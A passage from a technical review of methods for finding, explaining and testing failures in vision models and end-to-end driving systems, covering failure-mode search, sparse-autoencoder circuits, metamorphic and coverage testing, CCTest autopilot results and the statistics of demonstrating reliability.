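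Five images are too few for a reliable estimate. A model that fails on 30 per cent of one kind of scene has about a one in six chance of failing on at least three of five images. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore took the ten worst sets from each search and tested each on 20 new images. They did this for Gemini 3 Flash at four levels of reasoning effort and for four other models, which makes 80 sets per search method. The table shows how many still had a failure rate of at least 80 per cent.

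| Search method | Driving | Household hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 28 of 80 | 5 of 80 |
| Adding concepts step by step | 68 of 80 | 10 of 80 |
| With the statistical model | 79 of 80 | 26 of 80 |

The driving results held up very well, but most of the household results did not. Failures were much rarer in the household scenes, so more of the apparent failure modes there were probably due to chance. The household images also came from an image generator instead of a simulator.

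A developer can't predict a failure rate by adding up the risks of individual objects. If an obstruction and a traffic cone contributed to errors independently, scenes with both should have led to errors 39.7 per cent of the time, but the actual rate was 5.7 per cent.

The failure rate includes overcautious answers, so it is not a collision rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, called for an emergency stop for a distant barrier in fog. The other four models failed between 76 and 88 per cent of the time on the ten driving sets where one version of Gemini did worst. Chaudhary and colleagues interpret this as a shared blind spot, but models that all disagreed with a debatable rule would produce the same result.

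Revelio treats the model as a black box, so it can't show why a set of concepts causes failures. Another test by Chaudhary and colleagues suggests that the cause is not always in the vision part of the model. Models recognised a tipped glass, a running child or a covered socket with more than 92 per cent accuracy, but still failed on 22 to 28 per cent of the household questions about them. *Does It Fail to See or Fail to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for sorting such errors into failures to perceive, recognise and recall knowledge.

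### Locating an error with a second model

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) look inside a failing network. They had no correct version of it for comparison, so they used a second model as the reference. The failing network was ResNet18, a small convolutional classifier for ten kinds of object, which misclassified 163 of 5,000 test images (96.7 per cent accuracy). The pair's second model was CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, so the experiment used a ViT as the reference and did not debug one.

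The method divides ResNet18 into an encoder, which produces an embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into a class. Hu and colleagues trained a matrix M and a vector d so that Mz + d, where z is ResNet18's embedding of an image, came as close as possible to CLIP's embedding of the same image. They could then use CLIP to classify the translated embedding. Suppose ResNet18 classifies a ship as a dog. If CLIP classifies the translated embedding as a ship, the encoder probably worked correctly and the error is in the head. If CLIP classifies it as a frog, the error is more likely to be in the encoder.

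CLIP classified 145 of the 163 images correctly when given them directly. The method attributed the diagnosed model's errors on 61 of these 145 images to the encoder and on the other 84 to the head. To check the method, the researchers randomly damaged some of ResNet18's weights. When the damage was throughout the encoder, the method attributed 91 per cent of the errors to the encoder, and when it was in the head, 98 per cent to the head. But when they damaged only the encoder's third group of layers, out of four, the method wrongly attributed 72 per cent of the errors to the head. The method can therefore suggest whether to examine the encoder or the head, but it cannot yet identify the layer.

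The translation also lets researchers describe errors in words. CLIP can compare an embedding with phrases, so the researchers could test whether a truck's embedding was closer to "wheels" than to "tail". In the eight truck images with encoder errors, comparisons involving wheels or lettering differed most from those for correctly classified trucks. A developer might therefore collect more pictures of trucks with visible wheels and lettering, although eight images are little evidence for that decision. Hu and colleagues left retraining and repair for future work.

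The approach depends on having a better model as a reference. CLIP was right on 98.8 per cent of the test images, but there may be no such reference for an unusual scanner or a rare disease. The translation accounts for only about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's embeddings, and some of the loss could be mistaken for an encoder error.

Hu and colleagues also tried to detect mistakes while the network was running, but their reported results are inconsistent. They claim about 80 per cent accuracy in the introduction, and their table lists detection rates of 50 to 100 per cent for individual classes. The overall rate in the same table is 16.3 per cent, which is impossible if the class rates are right.

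### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers can also search for the cause in the model's own activations, but polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a token as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses the following version:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

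Here x is the token and b is a learned offset. The matrix W_enc computes one activation for each possible feature, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to 0. The matrix W_dec then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from the remaining features. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to have a narrower meaning than a neuron does.

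Take a token with only two numbers, x = (4, 3), an offset of (1, 1) and three possible features.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Subtract the offset | (3, 2) |
| Feature 1, with weights (1, 0) | 3 |
| Feature 2, with weights (0, 1) | 2 |
| Feature 3, with weights (0.7, 0.7) | 3.5 |
| Keep only the largest (k = 1) | Feature 3, at 3.5 |
| Multiply by the decoder weights (0.7, 0.7) and add the offset | (3.45, 3.45) |
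| Remaining error | (0.55, −0.45) |

Each layer of a real ViT has thousands of possible features. The researchers trained autoencoders for every layer of three ViTs and chose ones that explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in the tokens. People then labelled about 6,600 features by hand, using the images and patches that activated each one most strongly. Features in early layers mostly responded to colours and lines, and those in later layers to parts of objects and whole objects. Features in the middle layers were harder to name, and some seemed to represent things like the gap between two objects.

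### A readable substitute for a ViT

The residual replacement model links these features into a simplified version of the network. It replaces the tokens at each layer with their features, plus an error term for whatever the autoencoder could not rebuild. To keep the result small, it averages each feature over all the tokens. It then estimates how much each feature u affects a class score m through a feature d in the next layer:

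I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

The two derivatives measure how much the class score changes with d and how much d changes with u, and u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. In an example where u has an activation of 5 and a median of 1, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 0.2 to the class score. The importance of the link is then 0.2 × 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 0.4.

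To explain a decision, the method picks the features in the last layer that matter most for the class, then the features in the previous layer that most affect those, and so on back to the first layer. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, this produced a sequence a person can follow, with features for green dominating the early layers, then round shapes in layer 6, round fruit in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smith apples in layer 9.

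The researchers tested how much of the class score such a circuit recovers when all other features are set to their medians:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

If the full model scores 10, the model with every feature set to its median scores 2, and the circuit scores 9, faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5 per cent. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes, using 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

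| Contents of the circuit | ViT trained with labels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The selected features therefore account for most of the class score, especially in the ViT trained with labels. But a circuit can reproduce the score for "pedestrian" while the score for another class rises above it, so the 94 per cent figure isn't how often the substitute gives the same answer as the original. The researchers also counted any value above 100 per cent as 100, so a circuit that overshot the original score counted as a perfect match. Some circuits include an error term, which has no readable meaning.

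The links between features are less certain than the final score. When the researchers removed the selected features from one layer, the activations of the selected features in later layers fell by an average of 54.5 per cent in the ViT trained with labels. Removing random features instead reduced them by 35.6 per cent. The circuit thus captures real causal connections, but much of the later features' activation remains without the earlier ones.

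Averaging over tokens also removes information about location. For the missed pedestrian, a circuit might show that a feature for reflections lowered the pedestrian score, but not which patches activated that feature. The method also skips the attention heads and MLPs, so it doesn't explain how they turn one set of features into the next.

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google. They train small networks to imitate the output of each MLP, then change individual features and observe how the answer changes. However, they make these changes in the substitute model instead of the original and judge the results by inspection. They also trace only the part that processes language. For the image encoder, they rely on attention rollout, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

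### Repairing the model without creating new errors

The residual replacement model's developers used it to correct errors in seven ImageNet classes for which earlier research had found shortcuts. For example, the classifier associated "freight car" with graffiti, which is common on freight cars in the training images. For each class, the developers drew the circuit for a single image, found the feature for the misleading cue and switched it off.

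They measured success by how well the model distinguished pictures of the object from pictures that contained only the misleading cue. A value of 1 would mean that the model gave every picture of a freight car a higher "freight car" score than every picture with only graffiti, and 0.5 is chance. The average for the seven classes rose from 0.854 to 0.904, compared with 0.917 for SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all the training images of a class. Accuracy on ImageNet as a whole fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent.

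Switching off the features reduced the errors, which is direct evidence that the features contributed to them. But the researchers already knew which cues to look for, and a person had to recognise them in the circuit. Overall accuracy is also a weak check for new errors. A loss of 0.1 percentage points is negligible if spread evenly across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but if one model contained all seven edits and the whole loss fell on the seven edited classes, it would affect about one in seven of their images.

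Filiot and colleagues attempted a larger repair, on the hospital signatures in pathology models. They fine-tuned ten models with the same method, without labels. The average robustness index on the PathoROB benchmark rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and Phikon-v2's rose from 0.47 to 0.81. PathoROB's version of the index is on a different scale from de Jong and colleagues' original.

They also clustered Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph-node images and compared the clusters with each image's medical centre and cancer status. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, fine-tuning reduced agreement with the centre from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised agreement with cancer status from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five centres had supplied images for the fine-tuning, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar hospitals.

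To locate the change, Filiot and colleagues tested whether H-Optimus-0, another of the ten models, could match images of the same tissue from different scanners. After fine-tuning, it reached a given level of performance about eight layers earlier than before. The repair therefore changed the inner layers as well as the output, but the test doesn't identify the features responsible.

Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off between robustness and performance, which is true of the averages for most models but not of every task. Five of the ten models lost between 0.4 and 2.9 points out of 100 on predicting HER2 status, which helps doctors choose a treatment for breast cancer. These differences may be due to chance, but a hospital that uses a model for this task would need to check. The researchers acknowledge that the robustness index doesn't measure how often a diagnostic system makes mistakes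 at a new hospital. They work for Waiv, whose own model was among the ten. The main text doesn't explain the fine-tuning method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

Both repairs started from causes that earlier research had already identified, the graffiti and the hospital signatures. Revelio finds failures that nobody had described, but it doesn't identify their internal causes or repair them. An engineer investigating missed pedestrians could combine these methods by searching for scenes in which the model fails, tracing the features active in them and switching off the ones that seem responsible. None of these studies has carried out all these steps on a ViT. The engineer would also have to test the edited model on many other scenes, because a feature that makes the model miss a pedestrian in one photograph may help it recognise a wet road in another.

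## What a test of the whole system can show

After switching off a feature, an engineer still has to check how the car drives. The direct way is to run the whole system, from camera image to driving command. This requires no access to weights or activations and works for both modular and end-to-end systems.

How much the engineer learns depends on the system's testability. The tester has to be able to produce the condition of interest, observe enough to interpret the result, and use a test oracle, which is whatever decides if the output is correct. All three are difficult with a network that turns camera images directly into steering angles, as PilotNet did, for example when the tester wants to know how it handles a pedestrian who steps off the kerb at night.

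Nobody would stage this with a real person, and it may not happen during months of ordinary driving. Recorded drives are safer, but a recording shows what the camera saw while a human was driving, regardless of the steering angle the network returns. As Guan and colleagues explain, a learned driver that strays from the human's path can end up in situations that are rare in its training data, where its mistakes compound. Replaying a recording never puts the network in those situations. In a simulator, the network's own commands move the car, but the images only approximate a real street. With a modular car, the tester could also send the planner a message such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". The steering network accepts only images, so the tester has to render a convincing one for every condition.

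Now suppose the network returns an angle of 0 degrees. It may have failed to detect the pedestrian, or it may have detected the pedestrian without having learned to steer around people. The tester can repeat the scene without the pedestrian. If the angle stays at 0, the pedestrian had no influence on it, but either explanation could still be true.

An oracle is also hard to find. If a human driver steered 3 degrees to the left and the network steers 5, both may be safe. Many benchmarks measure how far a planned path lies from the one a human drove. Guan and colleagues warn that this often fails to measure collision avoidance, progress or compliance with traffic rules. If one path passes half a metre closer to a pedestrian than the human's path did, and another passes a metre and a half further away, the closer one scores better. Even a collision doesn't prove that the system failed, because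 some collisions are unavoidable. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop, so no system could stop it in time for a pedestrian who steps out 5 metres ahead.

### Comparing two outputs when the right answer is unknown

Testers can do without the right answer if they know how the outputs for two related images should compare. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, write such a metamorphic relation as

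M(x, x̃, f(x), f(x̃)) = True

where x is an image, x̃ is an altered version of it, and f(x) and f(x̃) are the system's outputs. For the steering network, a tester might require that light mist changes the angle by no more than 2 degrees:

|f(x̃) − f(x)| ≤ 2°

The table applies this relation to three invented cases. Negative angles mean left, and the tester doesn't know the angle in the second column.

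| Scene | Angle needed | Original image | With mist | Difference | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bend | −6.0° | −6.0° | −5.2° | 0.8° | Pass |
| Another left bend | −6.0° | −6.0° | −1.0° | 5.0° | Fail |
| Pedestrian ahead, free lane to the left | −8.0° | 0.0° | 0.1° | 0.1° | Pass |

In the second case, the test exposes an error without anyone working out the correct angle, although the difference alone doesn't show which output is wrong. In the third case, the outputs agree and the car hits the pedestrian both times. A metamorphic test checks consistency, so it can't detect a mistake that the system makes consistently. Many learned errors are of this kind. For example, a model that never recognises pedestrians away from zebra crossings would pass any number of tests that add mist, rain or noise.

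The relation can also be wrong. If a tester requires a car to keep its speed when fog is added, a system that sensibly slows down will fail the test.

Chowdhury and D'Souza used metamorphic relations to test the vision system of a railway maintenance vehicle. Its object detector had to satisfy the following conditions when they added snow, fog, blur or noise to an image:

- Every object detected in the altered image must also be among the original detections.
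- The boxes around these objects must overlap the original boxes by more than 0.9, measured as the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.
- The objects must keep their labels.

The second condition is strict. A detector fails it if a 100-pixel-wide box moves 6 pixels sideways, which reduces the overlap to 94/106, or 0.89. Yet a detector that loses every object in the fog satisfies all three conditions, because no objects remain to check. For a system that must not miss obstacles, a tester would need to add a condition that important objects stay detected.

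### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Testers also need a way to judge whether they have tested enough. In ordinary software they often use coverage, which measures how much of a system or its input range the tests have exercised. Code coverage counts the statements, branches or paths that the tests have run, as Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. If a program has the rule "if there is a pedestrian, brake; otherwise drive on", tests on empty roads run only one of the two branches. Branch coverage is then 50 per cent, and the tester can see that the braking code has never run.

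Code coverage is of little use for a ViT, which performs the same multiplications for every image. One photograph of an empty road runs practically all of its code. In 2017, the developers of the testing tool DeepXplore therefore proposed counting neurons instead. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give a general formula for this kind of measure:

coverage(f, D) = Σ φ(f(u, D)) / |U|

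Here f is the network, D is the set of tests, and U is the set of units, over which the sum runs. For each unit u, f(u, D) is the list of values it takes during the tests, and φ turns that list into a score. In the original version, each unit is a neuron, and φ is 1 if the neuron's highest value reaches a threshold t and 0 otherwise. With four neurons, two test images and a threshold of 0.5, the calculation looks like this:

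| Neuron | Image 1 | Image 2 | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | No |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No |

Neuron coverage is 2/4, or 50 per cent. Lowering the activation threshold to 0.35 raises it to 75 per cent without any new tests. More importantly, a tester learns much less from an uncovered neuron than from an uncovered branch. The tester knows which test is missing for the braking branch because a programmer wrote it for a purpose, whereas nobody specified what neuron 2 should respond to.

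Other criteria use larger units, such as a whole layer. One adds up the absolute covariances between a layer's neurons, which measure how strongly their values vary together. This sum captures combinations of activity that the simple count misses, but it has no upper limit, so a tester can't say what share of the network remains untested.

It is uncertain whether higher coverage finds more failures. Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 studies of coverage-guided testing, which generates or selects test inputs to increase coverage. They say the method assumes a link between coverage and errors, and they list the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

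Ren and colleagues examined the question for transformers, but only for language models. They applied several coverage criteria to five models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMa. To separate the effect of errors from the effect of novelty, they compared inputs that caused errors with noisy inputs that did not. The erroneous inputs added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than the noisy ones, so most of the coverage gained from an erroneous input came from its novelty.

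Coverage did better as a measure of diversity. It reflected the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and the diversity of their categories in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide the generation of new inputs slightly increased the number that fooled the model, by 4.56 per cent according to the paper's abstract and 3.35 per cent according to its introduction.

Whether these figures apply to vision transformers is uncertain. According to Ren and colleagues, most earlier research on coverage dealt with fully connected and convolutional networks for images, and few studies had tried transformers. The simple count may also be too easy to satisfy in a ViT. Each MLP neuron takes a separate value for each of the 197 tokens, so one image gives it 197 chances to reach the threshold. If each chance were 1 per cent and independent of the others, a single image would cover the neuron with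 a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁷, or 86 per cent. Coverage could approach its maximum after a few photographs. Counting only MLP neurons would also ignore the attention weights, so it wouldn't show whether the tests had produced different patterns of attention.

### Four autopilots in critical situations

Driving simulators allow testers to choose situations by their difficulty instead of by what happens inside the network. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes such tests of four research systems in the CARLA simulator. TransFuser and InterFuser use transformers to combine camera images with laser measurements, LMDrive is built around a language model that accepts images, and MILE computes driving commands directly from its sensor input. None of them is a plain ViT, so the results concern end-to-end driving systems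 in general.

Their method, CCTest (critical configuration testing), creates situations that are as difficult as possible but still have a safe solution. If an accident happens, the tester can blame the autopilot, which solves part of the oracle problem. Most scenes involve the tested car, another car that approaches with priority at the speed limit, and a stationary car further along the tested car's route. The tested car can either wait or go. At a junction with a yield sign, it can safely wait if

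B(vₑ) ≤ xₑ

and it can safely go if

V × AT(vₑ, xₑ + c) ≤ xₐ and B(AV(vₑ, xₑ + c)) ≤ x_f

The tested car has speed vₑ and is xₑ metres from the junction, which is c metres long. The other car travels at the speed limit V and is xₐ metres from the junction. The stationary car leaves x_f metres of free road beyond the junction. B(v) is the distance the tested car needs to stop from speed v. AT(v, x) is the time it needs to cover x metres while accelerating from v, and AV(v, x) is its speed at the end of those x metres. The researchers measured these three functions for each autopilot.

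Suppose the tested car drives at 4 m/s, can stop within 1.9 metres, and is 1.9 metres from a junction 20 metres long. It has to cover 21.9 metres to clear the junction. If that takes 4.4 seconds and the other car drives at 5 m/s, the other car must start at least 22 metres away. The tested car, now also travelling at 5 m/s, needs another 2.3 metres to stop behind the stationary car. If either distance is shorter, the tested car should wait. CCTest concentrates on distances around these limits, where an autopilot has to switch from waiting to going.

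The simulator can produce slightly different sensor data for the same situation, so the researchers ran each test five times. In one merging test, InterFuser's five runs had four outcomes: a safe merge, a safe stop and two kinds of collision. Five runs can expose an unstable system, but estimating how often a rare failure occurs takes far more.

| Situation | Main failures |
|---|---|
| Merging onto a main road | All four had collisions, mostly near the limit between waiting and going. TransFuser and LMDrive sometimes left the road |
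| Changing lanes | MILE, TransFuser and LMDrive never changed lanes, even when it was safe. InterFuser sometimes had collisions |
| Crossing at a yield sign | None of the four waited safely. LMDrive often turned right instead of driving straight on |
| Crossing at traffic lights | InterFuser, MILE and LMDrive drove through a steady red light in additional checks |

MILE shows how narrow the dangerous range of distances can be. When it merged from a standstill, it waited safely if the other car was up to 7.5 metres away and merged safely if the distance was at least 12.5 metres. At 10 metres it crashed in all five runs, except when the stationary car left no room to merge. Tests at only 5 and 15 metres would have missed these crashes.

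InterFuser was less cautious at the yield sign. Approaching at 4 m/s, it drove into the junction in every run where the other car started between 2.5 and 15 metres away. All four autopilots also failed some tests despite passing harder versions of them, so the tests don't establish a single level of difficulty above which a system becomes unsafe.

A good score on the traffic-light tests can be misleading. In the critical tests, the light turned yellow just as the car reached its stopping distance, and a car going fast enough could cross before the side road got a green light. InterFuser crossed safely in 140 of 150 runs. But when Li, Sifakis and colleagues gave it the easier test of stopping at a steady red light, it drove through. It may have ignored traffic lights, which happened to be safe in most of the critical tests.

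### What the results could not say about causes

CCTest records behaviour, such as a collision or a change of route, but doesn't trace it to a part of the system. Additional experiments could rule out some explanations. When MILE and LMDrive did not change lanes, the researchers removed all other cars and gave the two models a route that required a lane change. Both models still stayed in their lane, so traffic was not the reason. But they may have failed to use the route instruction, or never learned the manoeuvre because it was rare in training. These causes need different repairs, but the car's path is the same for both.

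For TransFuser, the researchers found a plausible reason why it always stopped at the lights. Its top speed was 4 m/s, so it needed at least 5 seconds to cross a 20-metre junction, plus a little longer to reach it, while the yellow and all-red phases together lasted only 5 seconds. This explanation required only a speed measurement and some arithmetic. A measurement like this could not show why InterFuser ignored a red light, because the reason lies in what its network learned.

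The low top speeds, between 4 and 6.5 m/s (14 to 23 km/h), also limit the results. Li, Sifakis and colleagues acknowledge that some defects may appear only at higher speeds. They also based each autopilot's tests on its own measured acceleration and braking, so a system that drives slowly or brakes weakly gets tests adjusted to those weaknesses.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same autopilots on the CARLA Leaderboard, a benchmark with longer routes and random traffic. It gives each drive a score

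S = R × Π pᵢ^nᵢ

where R is the percentage of the route completed, nᵢ is the number of incidents of type i, pᵢ is the penalty factor for that type, and Π multiplies the factors together. The factor is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 90 per cent of its route, hits one vehicle and runs two red lights scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7², or 26.

A single score does not show how a system failed. On one set of 36 routes, MILE scored 19.3 and LMDrive 19.5, but MILE completed 91 per cent of the distance with many accidents and violations, while LMDrive completed only 24 per cent with relatively few. The score also does not reflect who was at fault. Surrounding cars caused 25 of the 104 accidents in ordinary traffic. TransFuser ranked second overall, although it caused the most accidents in ordinary traffic.

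The Leaderboard recorded no merging collisions for InterFuser, TransFuser or LMDrive, while CCTest produced them for all four systems. But the Leaderboard also recorded frequent red-light violations, up to 2.89 per kilometre for LMDrive, which CCTest's regular tests were not designed to catch. A tester needs both ordinary and critical situations, because each can reveal failures that the other misses.

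### The dispute over modular systems

Critics of end-to-end driving value the intermediate outputs of a modular system, which help an engineer locate a failure after a collision. A tester can also check each part separately with its own oracle, which is useful because a person can mark the pedestrians in a photograph much more easily than choose the one correct steering angle.

Passing these separate tests doesn't guarantee that the parts work together. Suppose the specification allows the detector to misplace a pedestrian by 0.8 metres, and the planner passes its test if it keeps the car 0.7 metres from the reported position. Both parts pass, but together they can steer the car into the pedestrian. Chowdhury and D'Souza note more generally that tests of isolated components miss faults that arise from their interaction, while tests of the whole system reveal a failure without showing which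 component caused it.

Useful information can also be lost between modules, for example when a detector is 45 per cent confident that a shape is a pedestrian but reports only objects above 50 per cent. The planner then treats the road as empty, although it might have slowed the car if it had received the uncertain detection. Guan and colleagues add that information may reach the planner late. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds.

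Developers of research systems have responded differently. UniAD's developers kept the intermediate tasks but, according to Guan and colleagues, argued that these should serve planning. InterFuser's developers added a safety module outside the network to adjust the planned speed for nearby vehicles and obstacles. InterFuser had the highest Leaderboard score on all four sets of routes, but the module did not prevent the collisions in CCTest or make the car stop at red lights.

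Li, Sifakis and colleagues compared their results with an earlier CCTest study of four modular autopilots. The modular autopilots also had accidents and broke traffic rules, so a modular design did not guarantee safety. But some failures were more common among the end-to-end systems, as the table shows.

| Behaviour | End-to-end | Modular |
|---|---|---|
| Waited safely at a yield sign in at least some tests | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
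| Too cautious to change lanes | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Failed a test but passed a more difficult one | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

This is weak evidence about the two designs in general. The end-to-end systems were research prototypes, while the modular group consisted of two open driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and the built-in autopilots of two simulators, so the groups differed in much more than whether they had modules. And because the comparison measured how well the systems drove, it doesn't test the critics' main claim that failures in modular systems are easier to locate.

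### Locating a failure among several networks

SETA, the method that Chowdhury and D'Souza applied to the railway vehicle, tries to do this. The vehicle's vision system has an object detector and five classifiers. If the detector finds a speed sign, for instance, it calls a classifier that reads the speed limit. SETA runs the system on an original and an altered image, records which networks each image activates, and checks every network's outputs against its metamorphic relations. SETA counts a test as a system failure if any network violates a relation.

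The earliest violation in the sequence is not necessarily the cause, because an upstream network may have made a small error that its relations don't cover. SETA therefore calculates how often each network i is involved across all failures:

FCᵢ = (failures in which network i violates a relation) / (all failures)

αᵢ = FCᵢ / Σ FCⱼ

The sum runs over all the networks. Suppose there are 200 failures. The detector violates a relation in 160 of them, and the speed-sign classifier does in 80. Their FC values are 0.8 and 0.4, so the detector gets two thirds of the attribution and the classifier one third.

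Chowdhury and D'Souza say that the scores show correlation, not causation, so these shares don't measure how much each network is to blame. If fog shifts the detector's box, the classifier receives a different part of the image and may change its answer even though it works as intended. The published algorithm can also give a point to the wrong network. During a failure, it adds a point to any network that one image activated and the other did not. If fog makes the detector miss a speed sign, the classifier is never called, so it gets the point even though the detector failed.

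The experiment did not test how well SETA locates failures, because the researchers did not plant any in known places. Only two of the five classifiers were active. The α values should by definition add up to 1 for each type of alteration, but the published values add up to 1.05 for changes in brightness and 0.25 for one kind of noise.

As a check, Chowdhury and D'Souza used SETA to estimate the accuracy of three convolutional classifiers. The estimates were within 2 percentage points of the measured values. SETA's estimate was lowest for a small custom network, at 81.3 per cent against 81.7 for VGG16, but VGG16 had the lowest measured accuracy, at 79.8 per cent against 80.0 for the custom network. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but the check doesn't show that SETA can identify the least accurate network.

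A modular system allows a more direct test than counting violations. The engineer can keep the foggy image but give the classifier the box that the detector found in the clear image. If the classifier now classifies the sign correctly, the shifted box caused the error. If it still fails, the fog affects the classifier itself. A network that maps an image directly to a steering angle has no box to replace, so the engineer would have to intervene in its internal activations.

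An engineer can look up whether an end-to-end system like UniAD detected a pedestrian, but the planner may rely on other information from the network. To test whether the planner used the detection, the engineer can remove it and run the planner again. If the planned path stays the same, the logged detection does not explain why the car braked or failed to brake.

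## From tested images to untested ones: statistics and proof

The tests described so far cover particular images and scenes, but a deployed system will process many others. Engineers can draw conclusions about those others in two ways. A statistical argument uses a run of successful tests to estimate an upper limit on how often the system fails. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including untested ones.

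### Three divided by the tolerated failure rate

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p, testers need a run so long that a system with failure probability p would complete it at most 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

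Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the number of trials is roughly

n ≈ 3 / p

For a tolerated failure rate p of 1 in 100, the exact calculation requires 299 trials without a failure, and the approximation gives 300. If the system fails once during the test, the required number of trials rises to about 4.7/p.

A system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, but this does not mean that the tested system is safe with a probability of 95 per cent.

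A test counts only if the failure in question could occur in it. A hospital that tolerates 1 missed tumour in 1,000 needs to test the model on 3,000 images with tumours, and the model must detect every tumour. If 1 patient in 100 has a tumour, the hospital has to screen about 300,000 people to collect those images.

The table applies the formula to several limits. The road figures are 2013 rates for human drivers in the United States. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used them as benchmarks for self-driving cars.

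| Tolerated rate | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

### Butler and Finelli on life-critical software

The last row is typical of what aviation demands of its most critical systems. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate such reliability. They worked at NASA and had flight-control programs in mind, but their argument applies to any system that testers treat as a black box.

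If a program receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with probability p, the probability that it fails within t hours is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

Butler and Finelli considered a limit of one in a billion on the probability of failure during a 10-hour flight. To meet it, a program that processes 10 inputs per second may fail on at most about 3 in 10¹⁵ of them. A program that just meets this limit runs for 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years, before it fails. Testers running 10 copies at once would still wait about 114,000 years on average to see a single failure.

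They also examined several ways to shorten the test. In one, developers fix each bug they find, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. For one experimental program, fixing six bugs had reduced the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

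Another option is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about 3 times in 10¹² runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions were run on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough requires as much testing as showing that a single program fails that rarely. Developers who combine several neural networks face the same difficulty, because networks trained on similar images can learn the same errors.

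Testing faster than real time helps only if the system handles few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing, while one that receives 10 inputs a second would need more than a million years. A driving system processing a stream of camera images is much closer to the second case.

### How many miles a car would have to drive

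Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for cars. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so 275 million miles would take 12.5 years. This assumes that nobody dies during the test, which is unlikely if the cars are only as safe as human drivers, who would cause about three deaths over that distance.

Other questions require much more driving. To estimate a death rate to within 20 per cent, testers must observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that a car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers takes 11 billion miles for a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the car is only 5 per cent safer, it takes 215 billion. The human benchmark also changes. The American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

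A manufacturer can test faster by using more than 100 cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls the RAND estimate of 400 years for 8.8 billion miles "just silly". He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in just over five months.

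Large fleets make the statistics feasible, but by then the cars are already on public roads. Kalra and Paddock were asking what a manufacturer could demonstrate before selling them. They recommend pilot studies because a gradual release reduces the risk. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes an approach in which safe driving by a limited number of cars supports a claim about the next stage of deployment.

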